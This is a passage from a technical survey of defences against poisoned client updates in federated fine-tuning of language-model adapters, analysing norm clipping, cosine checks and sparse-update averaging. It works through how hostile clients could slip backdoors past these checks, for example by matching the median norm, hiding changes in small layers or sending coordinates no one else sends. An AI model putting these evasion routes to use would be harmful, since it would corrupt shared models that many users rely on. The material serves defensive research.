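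The third use is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published model reveals little about whether any one client took part. Clipping limits what one client can contribute, and random noise then hides that contribution. In *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, López and Sant (2026) trained adapters for speech-recognition models that combine an audio encoder with a language model. Each client clipped its update to a norm of at most C = 1. The server averaged about n = 94 updates per round and added noise with standard deviation σC/n to every coordinate, where σ = 0.1. Over 2.7 million parameters, the noise has a norm of about 1.7, which is larger than the maximum norm of 1 for the average of the clipped updates.

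In this design the clients clip their own updates, so the server has to enforce the limit itself to protect the model from a hostile client that skips clipping. The limit is also fixed in advance, whereas TERRA computes new limits every round. At the start of one run by Luque and colleagues, the language-model part of the update had a norm of about 4, and 93% of clients exceeded the limit for that part. By round 40, only 25% to 40% did, so the fixed limit removed much more early in training than later.

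### The median or the minimum as a norm limit

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABBR, which clips whole updates after applying a distance-based filter. ABBR leaves an update unchanged if its norm is at or below the round's median, and scales longer updates down to the smallest norm in the round. The researchers reason that an update cut only to the median can still be longer than many honest ones and pull the average towards itself.

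Without a filter beforehand, the two limits would change the ten norms from the earlier example as follows.

| Clients | No clipping | Clipping to the median | ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five shortest, all honest | 0.8 to 1.1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Three longer honest clients | 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.15 each | 0.8 each |
| Two hostile clients | 3.0, 3.6 | 1.15 each | 0.8 each |
| Hostile share of total length | 43% | 22% | 18% |

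Clipping to the median norm achieves most of the reduction in the hostile share. Clipping to the minimum lowers that share slightly more, but shortens the three longer honest updates by a third or more. It also creates a jump at the median, because an update of norm 1.1 keeps its full length while one of norm 1.2 is cut to 0.8. Neither rule clips a hostile update whose norm stays at the median.

The minimum is also much easier to manipulate. An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest norms, but a single client can set the minimum. If the smallest norm in the example were 0.01, the server would cut all five updates above the median to 0.01, including three honest ones. ABBR takes the minimum over all clients in the round, so even an update that its filter has already rejected can set the limit. With sparse updates, an honest client with an overheated device could cause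 the same problem.

ABBR's tests show that clipping can limit the harm from hostile updates that a filter misses. FoolsGold, a filter that looks for clients with suspiciously similar updates, accepted every hostile update in the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. One of these attacks succeeded on 92% of the inputs with a trigger. With ABBR, FoolsGold still accepted the hostile updates, but clipping reduced the success rate to 2.7%. FLAME, another defence, already clips to the median, and adding ABBR only lowered its rate from 2.1% to 1.9%. The tests therefore support clipping in general more than the choice of the minimum. Zhang and colleagues also tried hostile updates designed to stay within the median norm. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% without a defence and 81.3% with FLAME and ABBR combined. FLAME's own filter was also active, so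 this result doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. All these experiments used image models with at most about 11 million parameters.

ABBR also shows that servers can limit norms without reading individual updates. Two servers each hold a secret share of every update, and neither share reveals anything on its own. The servers estimate norms from a random projection of each update, which has about 1,600 numbers in a ten-client round. With high probability, the projection preserves squared distances to within 10%.

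### Sparse updates have shorter norms

If all d coordinates of an update had the same magnitude a, a client that sent a fraction ρ of them would send an update with norm a√(ρd). Densities in the Thermo-FL simulation range from 5% to 50%, so two clients whose full updates have the same norm could send updates whose norms differ by a factor of √(0.50/0.05) = √10, or about 3.2. Top-k selection narrows this gap because the largest coordinates contain a disproportionate share of the squared norm, and the size of the remaining gap depends on how the magnitudes are distributed.

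| Distribution of coordinates | Squared length kept at 5% density | Squared length kept at 50% density | Ratio of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 5% | 50% | 3.2 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 28% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Laplace (more extreme values) | 42% | 97% | 1.5 |

Freezing layers widens the gap again. The hottest clients in Thermo-FL train only a fifth of the adapter's layers, which raises the ratio from 1.8 to about 2.5 if every layer would otherwise change by a similar amount and the coordinates are normally distributed.

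TERRA's filter has only an upper limit, so it never rejects a client for sending a small update, but it may reject cool devices when most of the others are hot. Suppose eight hot clients send norms of 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15, and two cool clients send 1.80 and 1.85. The median is 1.025, the MAD is 0.10 and the limit is 1.275. The server rejects both cool clients, although they sent the most complete updates. Hot devices freeze the early layers first, so the cool clients may also be the only ones that trained those layers, which would then not be updated in that round.

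The simulation by Shrestha and colleagues probably tested this situation very little. Its clients started at about 44°C, just below the 45°C threshold at which they begin to reduce their work. But each client sat out seven rounds in eight on average, so most probably stayed below that threshold and sent dense updates.

When most honest clients are cool, their large-norm updates raise the norm limit. A hostile client that sends only 5% of its coordinates can then make them about 1.8 times as large as an honest client would at that density and still have a typical norm. Clipping restricts a dense hostile update less, because the bound q√(ρd) is 3.2 times higher at 50% density than at 5%. If an update of ordinary norm is spread evenly over many coordinates, every coordinate can stay below the cap, and clipping then leaves the update unchanged.

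Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of coordinates sent would remove the gap between sparse and dense clients if all coordinates were equally large. After top-k selection it overcorrects, because sparse clients send only their largest values. With normally distributed coordinates, a client at 5% density would score 1.7 times higher than one at 50%, so the filter would tend to reject the sparser clients (hot devices) instead. A hostile client could also lower its score by adding coordinates with negligible values. Padding its update from 5% to 50% density would let it make its important coordinates 3.2 times larger with the same score.

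A better comparison uses the same number of coordinates for every client. The largest 5% of an update's coordinates are the same whether an honest client sends 5% or 50% of them, so the server can compute each norm from those alone. LASA similarly applies the same top-k selection to every update before measuring norms. The server would still need a limit on the full norm, which can be 3.2 times the norm of the largest 5% of coordinates when an update is evenly spread. This comparison also doesn't correct for frozen layers.

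### How one norm can hide a change in a small layer

A single norm mostly reflects the layers that change most. Luque and colleagues measured each adapter matrix's update in a model that joins the Whisper audio encoder to TinyLlama, a small language model. The norms were about 0.1 to 0.2 for language-model matrices and 0.01 to 0.02 for encoder matrices, a tenfold gap. Taking the middle of each range, 44 language-model matrices and 64 encoder matrices have a combined norm of

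√(44 × 0.15² + 64 × 0.015²) ≈ 1.00.

If a hostile client multiplies one encoder matrix's update by ten, the combined norm rises by only about 1%. In the first ten-client example, the filter's limit was 43% above the median, so the client could multiply that update by almost 70 and still pass. Coordinate clipping helps only in part, because TERRA sets one cap for all layers. A typical encoder coordinate in this model is about one-eighth the size of a typical language-model coordinate, so it can grow several times larger before it reaches a cap that mainly reflects the language model.

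The gap was smaller in Voxtral-Mini-3B, another speech model, with a ratio of only about 1.7. Luque and colleagues report a gap similar to TinyLlama's for Whisper combined with the language model EuroLLM, but their appendix describes the encoder's updates as the larger ones. An operator therefore has to measure the update norms in the model being used instead of assuming which layers have small updates.

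Separate limits for each layer make such changes easier to detect, but each limit has to match the size of that layer's updates. In their privacy experiments, which included no hostile clients, Luque and colleagues first divided the squared norm limit among the matrices by parameter count. This gave the encoder 73% of the squared limit despite its small updates, so the clients clipped the language-model part too heavily. The word error rate was 30.5%, compared with 19.6% under a single limit for the whole update. Equal limits for all matrices raised it to 99%, while reserving 5% of the squared limit for the encoder brought it back to 19.9%. Limits on individual matrices still do not measure the effective update directly, because factors with different norms can have the same product.

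Testing every layer also produces more false alarms. With a 4.6% false-alarm rate per test and 110 independent tests, more than 99% of honest clients would fail at least one. A false alarm does less harm in LASA, the method of Xu and colleagues, because the server discards only the layers that fail and still averages the client's other layers.

Sparse and frozen layers complicate this approach. If more than half the clients send nothing for a layer, its median norm and MAD are zero, so under TERRA's formula the server would reject every client that trained the layer. The server can compute the limit using only the clients that sent something for that layer, but if there are only two, it again rejects neither when it uses the usual median.

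## Checking the direction of an update

A directional check can stop a hostile client that reverses its update, which a limit on size cannot do. The server compares each update with a reference direction, its estimate of where training should go, and discards or downweights updates that point too far from it. The check's reliability depends on the accuracy of this reference, which researchers have obtained in several ways.

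### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity. For an update u and a reference g,

cos(u, g) = ⟨u, g⟩ / (‖u‖ · ‖g‖),

where ⟨u, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying an update by a positive number leaves its cosine unchanged, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses the sign. The check therefore complements a norm filter.

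In the Krum example of seven clients with two-parameter updates, if the reference points along the honest mean, (6, 3), the hostile update (−15, −4) has a cosine of −0.98 with the reference. Client 6, the honest client with unusual data, sent (11, 7), which has a cosine of 0.99. Multi-Krum with m = 5 dropped this update because it lay far from the others, but a directional check keeps it because it points in nearly the same direction as the reference, and the check ignores its length.

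The direction of a real adapter update is much harder to judge. Nearly all pairs of vectors with millions of coordinates are close to perpendicular, so the decision may depend on cosines of a few hundredths.

### Where the reference comes from

TERRA uses a running average of past global updates. If Δ̄ is the global update from the previous round, the server computes

new g = β · old g + (1 − β) · Δ̄.

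The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rounds lose weight. At β = 0.9, the latest global update has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the last seven together 52%. This reference needs no data and no extra communication, but it assumes that the earlier rounds were mostly clean and that training should continue in roughly the same direction.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, relied on clean data instead. The operator collects a small root dataset, typically 100 examples. In every round the server trains the current model on it, exactly as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀. It then does the following:

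1. It computes each client's cosine with g₀ and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
2. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Clients with cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6 get weights of two-thirds, one-third and zero. Every update with a positive weight points less than 90 degrees from g₀, so the combined step does too, and it is never longer than g₀. This holds even when most clients are hostile, when Krum and the median offer no guarantee. On handwritten digits, FLTrust withstood existing attacks with up to 90% hostile clients. Against an attack designed for FLTrust, it withstood up to around 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset. When negative cosines were not replaced with zero, the error rate on digits rose from 5% to 28% even without an attack.

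FLTrust relies on the root dataset instead of trusting the clients. Cao and colleagues tested this reliance on ten-class digit data by drawing a growing share of the root examples from one class. With 40% from that class, the error rate under attack was at most 8%. With 80%, the strongest attack raised it to 90%, and with 100%, the model failed even without an attack. They also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned. Their convergence proof assumes that the root data and the clients' data come from the same distribution. An operator who fine-tunes a language model for clinics and law firms would therefore need root examples that represent both, without being able to read either group's text.

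AlignIns, a third approach from the group that developed LASA, relies on agreement among clients (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*). The server gives each client two scores. The first is the cosine between the client's update and the global model's current parameters. The second measures how often the signs of the client's largest 30% of coordinates match the majority sign for those coordinates across all updates. The server rejects a client if either score is more than one standard deviation above or below the median. It rejects unusually high scores because hostile clients with a common goal may also agree unusually well. It then clips the remaining updates to their median norm.

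AlignIns relies on most clients being honest, and its robustness proof requires that fewer than a third are hostile. Its cut-off would also reject about 53% of honest clients if their scores were normally distributed and independent. Outliers from hostile clients widen the standard deviation, which reduces this share.

The tests by Xu and colleagues show how much direction alone achieves. They measured how often a backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 images:

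| Check | Similar data on all clients | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the global model | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Agreement with majority signs | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Both | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both, then clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Either directional score alone was enough to defend against the backdoor when clients held similar data. When their data was uneven, the backdoor still worked almost half the time with both scores in use, and the low final backdoor success rate depended on clipping.

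These were image models trained in full, and AlignIns would need changes for sparse adapters. Before training, the adapter holds only its starting values, so the cosine with the current parameters doesn't indicate where training should go. If a hot device sends 5% of its coordinates, at most a sixth of its "largest 30%" would be values it sent. The rest would be gaps, which count as disagreements wherever the other clients produced a majority sign. Counting only the coordinates a client sent would fix this, but if only one client sent a coordinate, it would always agree with the majority there.

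A server can also take the reference from the current round. In *H+* (2025), it first combines the updates with an existing robust rule and then measures how similar each update is to the result. To save computation, it makes the comparison on randomly chosen segments of the vectors. The four approaches place their trust differently:

| Reference | Method | What the server must trust |
|---|---|---|
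| Running average of global updates | TERRA | Earlier rounds, and a steady direction of training |
| Update computed on clean data | FLTrust | A clean and representative root dataset |
| Global model and majority signs | AlignIns | An honest majority in the current round |
| Robust combination of current updates | H+ | The rule that produced the combination |

Other defences do without a reference and group clients by their similarity to one another.

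### Comparing only the coordinates a client sent

With sparse updates, the server also has to decide what to do with the gaps. TERRA restricts the reference to the coordinates that client k sent. If m_k is the client's mask and Δ_k its sparse update, the score is

c_k = ⟨Δ_k, m_k ⊙ g⟩ / (‖Δ_k‖ · ‖m_k ⊙ g‖ + ε),

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server keeps the update if c_k is at least −0.05.

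Suppose the adapter has six coordinates, and the reference is

g = (2, −1, 2, 3, −3, 3),

which has a norm of 6. A client sends only the first three coordinates, with values 1, −2 and 2. Its mask is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and its update has a norm of 3.

1. The sum of the products is 1 × 2 + (−2) × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 8. The gaps add nothing.
2. Without the mask, the cosine is 8/(3 × 6) = 0.44.
3. With the mask, the reference becomes (2, −1, 2, 0, 0, 0), which has a norm of 3. The cosine is 8/(3 × 3) = 0.89.

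The client's update points in nearly the same direction as the reference on the coordinates it sent. The cosine with the full reference is lower because the reference's norm also includes three coordinates that the client left out. In FLTrust, which uses the cosine as a weight, filling the missing coordinates with zeros would halve this client's trust score.

The mask changes the size of the cosine but never its sign, because the sum of the products is the same with or without it. Shrestha and colleagues introduced it to avoid penalising sparse clients for coordinates they did not send. It does this if the threshold is positive. At 0.5, for instance, the client in the example would fail without the mask and pass with it. At a threshold of −0.05, the mask can only cause rejections, not prevent them, because it moves every cosine away from zero (apart from the tiny effect of ε). For example,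 a client with a cosine of −0.04 without the mask and −0.08 with it would be rejected only when the mask is used.

At a negative threshold, the mask is useful mainly because it holds all clients to the same standard. If the reference's length is spread evenly over the coordinates, an unmasked threshold of −0.05 corresponds to a masked one of −0.07 for a client at 50% density and −0.22 for a client at 5%. Without the mask, a hostile client could therefore get a more lenient test just by sending a sparser update.

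### What a threshold of −0.05 lets through

A cosine similarity threshold of −0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 93 degrees, so an update passes even if it points slightly away from the reference. This keeps honest clients' updates that are nearly at right angles to the reference, but it also admits updates that contribute nothing useful.

Random noise almost always passes the direction check. The cosine between a random vector with d coordinates and a fixed reference has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a million coordinates this is 0.001, so the threshold is 50 standard deviations from zero. If a client sends only 5% of the coordinates, or 50,000, the standard deviation rises to 0.0045 and noise still almost always passes. The standard deviation reaches 0.05 only at about 400 coordinates. Adding noise to an honest update mostly moves its cosine towards zero. Noise ten times the length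 of an update with a cosine of 0.30 reduces the cosine to about 0.03. The update still passes, so the norm filter has to catch it.

A reversed update gets the honest cosine with the opposite sign. If the honest cosine was 0.30, the reversed update scores −0.30 and the server rejects it. If it was 0.03, the reversed update scores −0.03 and passes. The check therefore catches a sign flip only when the honest update would have scored above 0.05. A stricter threshold catches more reversals but also rejects more honest clients:

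| Update | Cosine | Threshold −0.05 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, close to the reference | 0.30 | passes | passes | passes |
| Honest, unusual data | 0.03 | passes | passes | fails |
| Honest, very unusual data | −0.02 | passes | fails | fails |
| Random, a million coordinates | about ±0.001 | passes | passes half the time | fails |
| Reversed, originally 0.03 | −0.03 | passes | fails | fails |
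| Reversed, originally 0.30 | −0.30 | fails | fails | fails |

With a threshold of −0.05, the check excludes any update whose backward component, measured along the reference on the coordinates sent, is more than 5% of its length. It does not limit movement perpendicular to the reference. An update of length 1 can pass with a backward component of 0.05 and a perpendicular component of 0.999, in any of millions of perpendicular directions. The check also does not guarantee agreement on individual coordinates. An update can match the reference on coordinates that hold 48% of its squared length, reverse it on the remaining 52%, and still pass with a score of −0.04.

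A single cosine for the whole adapter, like a single norm, also hides layers with small updates. In the speech model with a tenfold gap between its language-model and audio-encoder updates, the encoder accounted for only about 1.4% of the squared length. An update that matched the reference except for a reversed sign on every encoder matrix would still have a cosine of 0.97.

Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that an update is honest. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* that corrupted updates can imitate the statistics of honest ones.

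### Honest clients that point elsewhere

Whether an honest cosine of 0.03 is realistic depends on how much clients' data differ. In *Breaking the Structural Identity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two clients separately on data with very different label distributions, using RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) and four text-classification datasets. The cosine between the two clients' effective updates was close to zero in most layers.

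TERRA compares a client with an average of many clients, which raises the cosine because individual peculiarities partly cancel. Suppose all updates have equal length and every pair has a cosine of p. The cosine between a new client's update and the mean of n others is then

p√n / √(1 + (n − 1)p).

With p = 0.01 and ten clients in the mean, the cosine is 0.03, and the server would miss a sign flip. With p = 0.1, it is 0.23, and the server would catch the flip. Averaging over more rounds also raises the cosine. At β = 0.9, the running average is about as smooth as a mean of 19 global updates, or 190 clients at ten per round, and the cosine reaches 0.08 even with p = 0.01. This calculation assumes that honest clients share one direction for the whole period, but the best direction changes as the model learns.

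Other measurements show more similarity, but they compare trained adapters rather than updates. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports cosines near 1 between some adapter modules of clients with uneven data. *CF-LoRA* (2026) compares 12 clients that started from the same adapter and finds their A factors stayed much more alike than their B factors. A shared random start makes the A factors similar before any training, so similar adapters do not imply that the clients changed them in the same direction.

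An honest client with a cosine of −0.06 fails TERRA's check, while a reversed copy of its update passes. If the client's data keep its cosine below the threshold, it fails in every round. Its updates never enter the running average, so they can't move the reference towards it. The resulting model serves this client worse, and the server's logs record only that the check keeps rejecting it. Shrestha and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on one task when they added the check to the norm filter without an attack.

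Clients whose updates have a low cosine may still benefit from each other's training. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the main directions of one client's trained update and let a client with different data train only the strength of each direction. This worked almost as well as training the whole adapter. Two updates can use the same directions at different strengths and still have a cosine of zero, as with strengths of (2, 1) and (1, −2) along the same two directions. A directional check would treat such clients as unrelated even though their updates use the same directions.

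### The first rounds and a reference that drifts

In the first round, TERRA has no past updates to average. Shrestha and colleagues allow the server either to skip the check or to build a reference from the updates that passed the norm filter. With the second option, each update is compared with an average that includes it. If ten updates of equal length are all at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their mean. A hostile update would therefore pass the check easily, just because it is part of the average.

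The simulation also used a two-round warm-up. The chance that at least one hostile client takes part in the warm-up is more than 99%, and the norm filter would not stop that client from sending a reversed update of ordinary length.

The test with two Jetson boards, in which the hostile client multiplied its update by −10, shows how much the first rounds can matter. If the attack had begun in the first round and both updates had passed the norm filter, the hostile update would have dominated the average even after clipping, which would have reduced only about the largest two-fifths of its values. The reference would then have pointed in the hostile update's direction, and the check would have favoured that client from then on. TERRA preserved accuracy in this test, so either the norm filter removed the hostile update, as it would if it used the lower median, or the attack started after some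 clean rounds.

Later in training, the running average withstands short disturbances. If all earlier global updates pointed one way and the latest ones are exact reversals of the same length, the reference reverses only after seven consecutive bad rounds at β = 0.9. Slow corruption is harder to resist. Suppose each global update combines a useful step of length 1 with a harmful step of length 0.2 at right angles to it. The reference soon contains the same mixture, so an update that points entirely in the harmful direction scores 0.20, while an honest client with unusual data might score only 0.03. Because the check compares new updates with those the server already accepted, it helps preserve any errors in them.

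FLTrust avoids this feedback because the server computes a new reference from clean data in every round. The server starts from the current global model, which earlier attacks may have damaged, but it does not use past updates directly in the reference.

### A client that chooses its own test

The mask-aware cosine is computed only over the coordinates a client sent. A hostile client can choose those coordinates, so it also chooses which part of the reference the server compares its update with.

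The reference is more informative for some layers than for others. If hot devices have frozen the early layers for many rounds, the running average there may be close to zero and rest on a few clients, so the server has little evidence for testing an update confined to those layers. Where the reference is exactly zero, the formula gives a cosine of 0, which passes. The server cannot simply reject every update that lacks a meaningful reference, because honest cool clients may be the first to train those layers.

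The server could record how much of the reference each test covers. In the six-coordinate example, the client's mask covers 9/36, or 25%, of the reference's squared length. A score of 0.89 based on a quarter of the reference is weaker evidence than the same score based on all of it. The server could limit the weight of clients with low coverage, though this would again affect hot devices most.

The server can also take the choice away from the client. The random segments in *H+* do this for complete updates, because a client doesn't know in advance which coordinates the server will compare. Sparse updates need long segments, because a segment of 1,000 coordinates would contain only about 50 sent by a client at 5% density. Chance alone would then produce cosines of about ±0.14, nearly three times the size of the −0.05 margin that TERRA allows.

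## Coordinates a client did not send

In Thermo-FL, clients send between 5% and 50% of their coordinates, so every update is missing at least half of them. The server combines the updates that pass its checks, and how it counts the missing coordinates affects how quickly the model learns and how much influence a hostile client has over a single coordinate.

### Two ways to average

Write w_k for the weight of client k, Δ_{k,j} for the value it sent for coordinate j, and m_{k,j} for entry j of its mask. Zero-filling computes

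Δ̄_j = Σ w_k m_{k,j} Δ_{k,j} / Σ w_k,

while mask-aware averaging computes

Δ̄_j = Σ w_k m_{k,j} Δ_{k,j} / Σ w_k m_{k,j}.

The sums run over the clients that passed the earlier checks. The two methods differ only in their denominators. Zero-filling divides by the total weight of all these clients, while mask-aware averaging divides by the total weight of those that sent coordinate j. Shrestha and colleagues add a tiny constant to the second denominator so a coordinate that no client sent comes out as zero.

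Suppose ten equally weighted clients take part, and four of them send 0.01 for one coordinate. If the server fills in zeros for the other six, the mean is 0.004 and the median is 0. A trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values leaves four zeros and two 0.01s, which average about 0.0033. These three results depend on how many clients send the coordinate. The mask-aware mean, which averages only the values sent, is 0.01.

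| Clients that send 0.01 | Zero-filled mean | Zero-filled median | Zero-filled trimmed mean | Mask-aware mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If four clients all send 0.01 for a coordinate and more than four send nothing, filling the gaps with zeros makes the median 0. Taking the median of only the values sent would give 0.01, but a median of four values can withstand only one hostile sender.

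Shrestha and colleagues describe mask-aware averaging as the last stage of TERRA. But in their experimental settings they mention a "FedAvg-style reduction after filtering", so it is unclear which average the full system used in the simulation.

### What a gap can mean

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the server should not treat a missing coordinate as a zero, because the client never sent a zero. The argument is convincing for frozen layers. If six of ten clients froze a layer and the other four changed a coordinate in it by 0.01, the server has no evidence that the six would have left that coordinate unchanged if they had trained the layer.

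With top-k selection, by contrast, the client computed a value for the missing coordinate but left it out because it was small. Suppose nine clients compute 0.001 for a coordinate and send nothing, while the tenth computes 0.02 and sends it. The mean of all ten computed values is 0.0029. Zero-filling gives 0.002, which is fairly close, but mask-aware averaging gives 0.02, about seven times the mean.

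The server can sometimes prove that the mask-aware mean is too large. Under top-k selection, the values a client omits from the layers it trained are no larger in magnitude than the smallest value it sent. In the earlier example, four of the ten clients sent 0.01. If the other six also trained the layer, and the smallest magnitude each of them sent was 0.008, the mean over all ten clients is at most 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.0088, which is below the mask-aware mean of 0.01.

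As a compromise, the server could divide by the total weight of the clients that trained the layer, whether or not they sent the coordinate. This gives 0.01 for the frozen layer and 0.002 for the coordinate that nine clients left out. The server would have to know which layers each client trained. In Thermo-FL it could guess this well, since devices always freeze the earliest layers first, so the earliest layer in which a client sent anything marks roughly where its training began. This suggestion follows from the formulas, and Shrestha and colleagues did not test it.

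### When only one client sends a coordinate

Mask-aware averaging preserves a signal sent by only a few clients, whether they are honest or hostile. If only one client sends a coordinate, its weight cancels and the average equals the value it sent. TERRA's clipping limits the magnitude of that value to a cap q, so the client can set the coordinate anywhere from −q to q. With zero-filling and ten equally weighted clients, the same client could move the coordinate by at most q/10.

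Shrestha and colleagues claim that their normalisation avoids attacks that manipulate supports. It does prevent one kind. If gaps counted as zeros, a hostile client could shrink a coordinate by withholding it, whereas under mask-aware averaging a client that withholds a coordinate has no effect on it. But a client can also add coordinates that few others send, and there the normalisation increases its influence. Their own bound on the hostile contribution to coordinate j makes this plain:

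hostile contribution ≤ q × (weight of hostile senders of j) / (weight of all senders of j).

When one of ten equally weighted senders is hostile, the bound is 0.1q. It rises to 0.5q when the hostile client and one honest client are the only senders, and to q when the hostile client is the only sender. A hostile client can raise its share further by exaggerating its dataset size. In the researchers' ablation, mask-aware averaging without the other stages scored 2.35% on GSM8K under a mix of attacks, so they concede that it does not protect the server by itself.

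How often a coordinate has only one sender depends on the density. If ten clients chose their coordinates independently and at random, the number of senders would follow a binomial distribution:

| Density of every client | No sender | One sender | At least three | At least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 32% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 35% | 39% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 19% | 47% | 7.8% |
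| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 95% | 62% |

If clients chose coordinates at random, 79% of the coordinates sent at 5% density would have exactly one sender. Honest clients partly agree on which coordinates matter, so real supports overlap more and the table overstates the problem. But a hostile client can concentrate on coordinates that others leave out.

The norm filter still limits the length of a malicious client's whole update. With ten clients, averaging under zero-filling would divide that length by ten, but mask-aware averaging adds the update to the model at full length if no other client sends the same coordinates. The same applies to honest clients, so if only one cool device trains the early layers, it alone determines how they change, including whatever is peculiar to its data.

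Changes to coordinates that honest clients rarely update may also last longer, since later rounds seldom overwrite them. This concern motivates *Neurotoxin* (2022), a paper on durable backdoors.

### Limiting the influence of a few senders

Two small changes to the mask-aware formula would reduce the influence of a client that is the only one to send a coordinate. Shrestha and colleagues tested neither change, and the figures here come from arithmetic rather than experiments.

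The server could leave a coordinate unchanged unless a minimum number of clients sent it. If up to f clients in the round are hostile, the minimum has to be at least f + 1 to guarantee an honest sender and 2f + 1 to guarantee an honest majority, because hostile clients can agree to send the same coordinates. For f = 2, these minimums are three and five. At 50% density, the server would still update 95% of the coordinates with a minimum of three and 62% with a minimum of five. At 5% density, it would update 1.2% with a minimum of three and almost none with a minimum of five, so the rule would stop most learning in rounds where every device is hot. It would also block updates to a layer that only one or two cool devices trained.

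Alternatively, the server could shrink coordinates with few senders instead of dropping them. If all clients have equal weight and c_j of them send coordinate j, it could compute

Δ̄_j = Σ m_{k,j} Δ_{k,j} / max(c_j, s).

Setting s = 1 gives mask-aware averaging, and setting it to the number of clients gives zero-filling. Values in between are a compromise between the two. If h hostile clients send a coordinate, their combined contribution is at most hq/s, even when no honest client sends it.

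| Rule, ten clients | Four honest clients send 0.01 | One hostile client sends q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling (s = 10) | 0.004 | 0.1q |
| Shrinking with s = 4 | 0.01 | 0.25q |
| Minimum of four senders | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mask-aware averaging (s = 1) | 0.01 | q |

Shrinking looks like the better default for sparse rounds, because a coordinate with one sender still moves a little. It also partly corrects the overestimate that top-k selection causes. But it does not distinguish an honest lone sender from a hostile one, and a hostile client that pushes the same coordinate in many rounds can still move it a long way.

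### Letting the server choose the coordinates

If every client sends the same coordinates, the server doesn't have to interpret missing values, and no coordinate comes from only one client. *FedREP* (Yang, Wang and Li, 2023) shows that sharing coordinates also helps distance-based aggregation rules. The paper splits the expected squared distance between two sparse honest updates into two parts. The first part is the squared difference between the clients' values on coordinates they both sent, and the second is the full squared value of each coordinate that only one of them sent.

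Suppose two clients have similar updates, (1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.2, 1.1), with a squared distance of 0.16. If each client sends only its two largest values and the rest are treated as zero, the updates become (1.2, 1.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.2, 1.1). Their squared distance is now 5.3, about 33 times as large, so Krum would treat them as far apart. The robustness guarantees also weaken, because they limit the error to a multiple of the spread of the honest updates, which has grown.

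Yang and colleagues therefore let clients agree on a set of coordinates before they send any values. Each client proposes an equal number of coordinates, mostly its largest, plus some random ones to hide which are which. The server broadcasts the union of the proposals, and every client sends its values for the whole union. The researchers proved that this never increases the expected squared distance between honest updates. A hostile client can still propose useless coordinates, but it doesn't gain sole control of them because honest clients also send their own values for them.

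Agreeing on a shared set of coordinates requires more bandwidth. If ten clients each propose 5% of the coordinates independently, the union covers about 40% of the adapter, so each client has to send about eight times as much as before. The method was designed for a modest number of organisations that all take part in every round. It fits overheated devices less well, because they may be unable to send the whole union and have no meaningful values for the layers they froze.

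Another option is for the server to draw the mask at random. In the method of Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, each round works as follows:

1. The server picks k of the d coordinates at random and sends the same mask to every client. A shared random seed is enough.
2. Each client sends its gradient on those coordinates, without any positions.
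3. The server multiplies the values by d/k, so that they are right on average, and adds them to a running average that it keeps for each client.
4. It applies a robust rule to these running averages and updates the model.

The running averages fill in the coordinates a client did not send with information from earlier rounds, so the robust rule compares much fuller vectors. Because all clients use the same mask, honest clients' running averages also cover the same coordinates.

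Gupta and colleagues tested the method with ten honest clients and one to nine hostile ones, using the trimmed mean as the robust rule. They compared it with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method in which each client draws its own random mask. On CIFAR-10 images, the shared-mask method reached over 70% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. On handwritten digits, with very uneven data and a density of 10%, the figures were 93.7% and 71.9%. The two methods also use different forms of momentum, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the shared mask. The models were image classifiers with at most 11 million parameters, and the clients sent gradients rather than the result of many local training steps.

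A random mask loses the main advantage of top-k selection. At 5% density, it keeps on average 5% of an update's squared length, while top-k keeps about 28% if the coordinates are normally distributed. Multiplying the kept values by 20 corrects the average but makes each round very noisy. In the convergence bound of Gupta and colleagues, sending a tenth of the coordinates multiplies by ten the part of the error that shrinks with training, so clients may need ten times as many rounds. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the smaller uploads made up for the extra rounds. In Yan and colleagues' adapter experiments, replacing FedSRD's selection with a random one lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 35.1 to 32.9, with no hostile clients.

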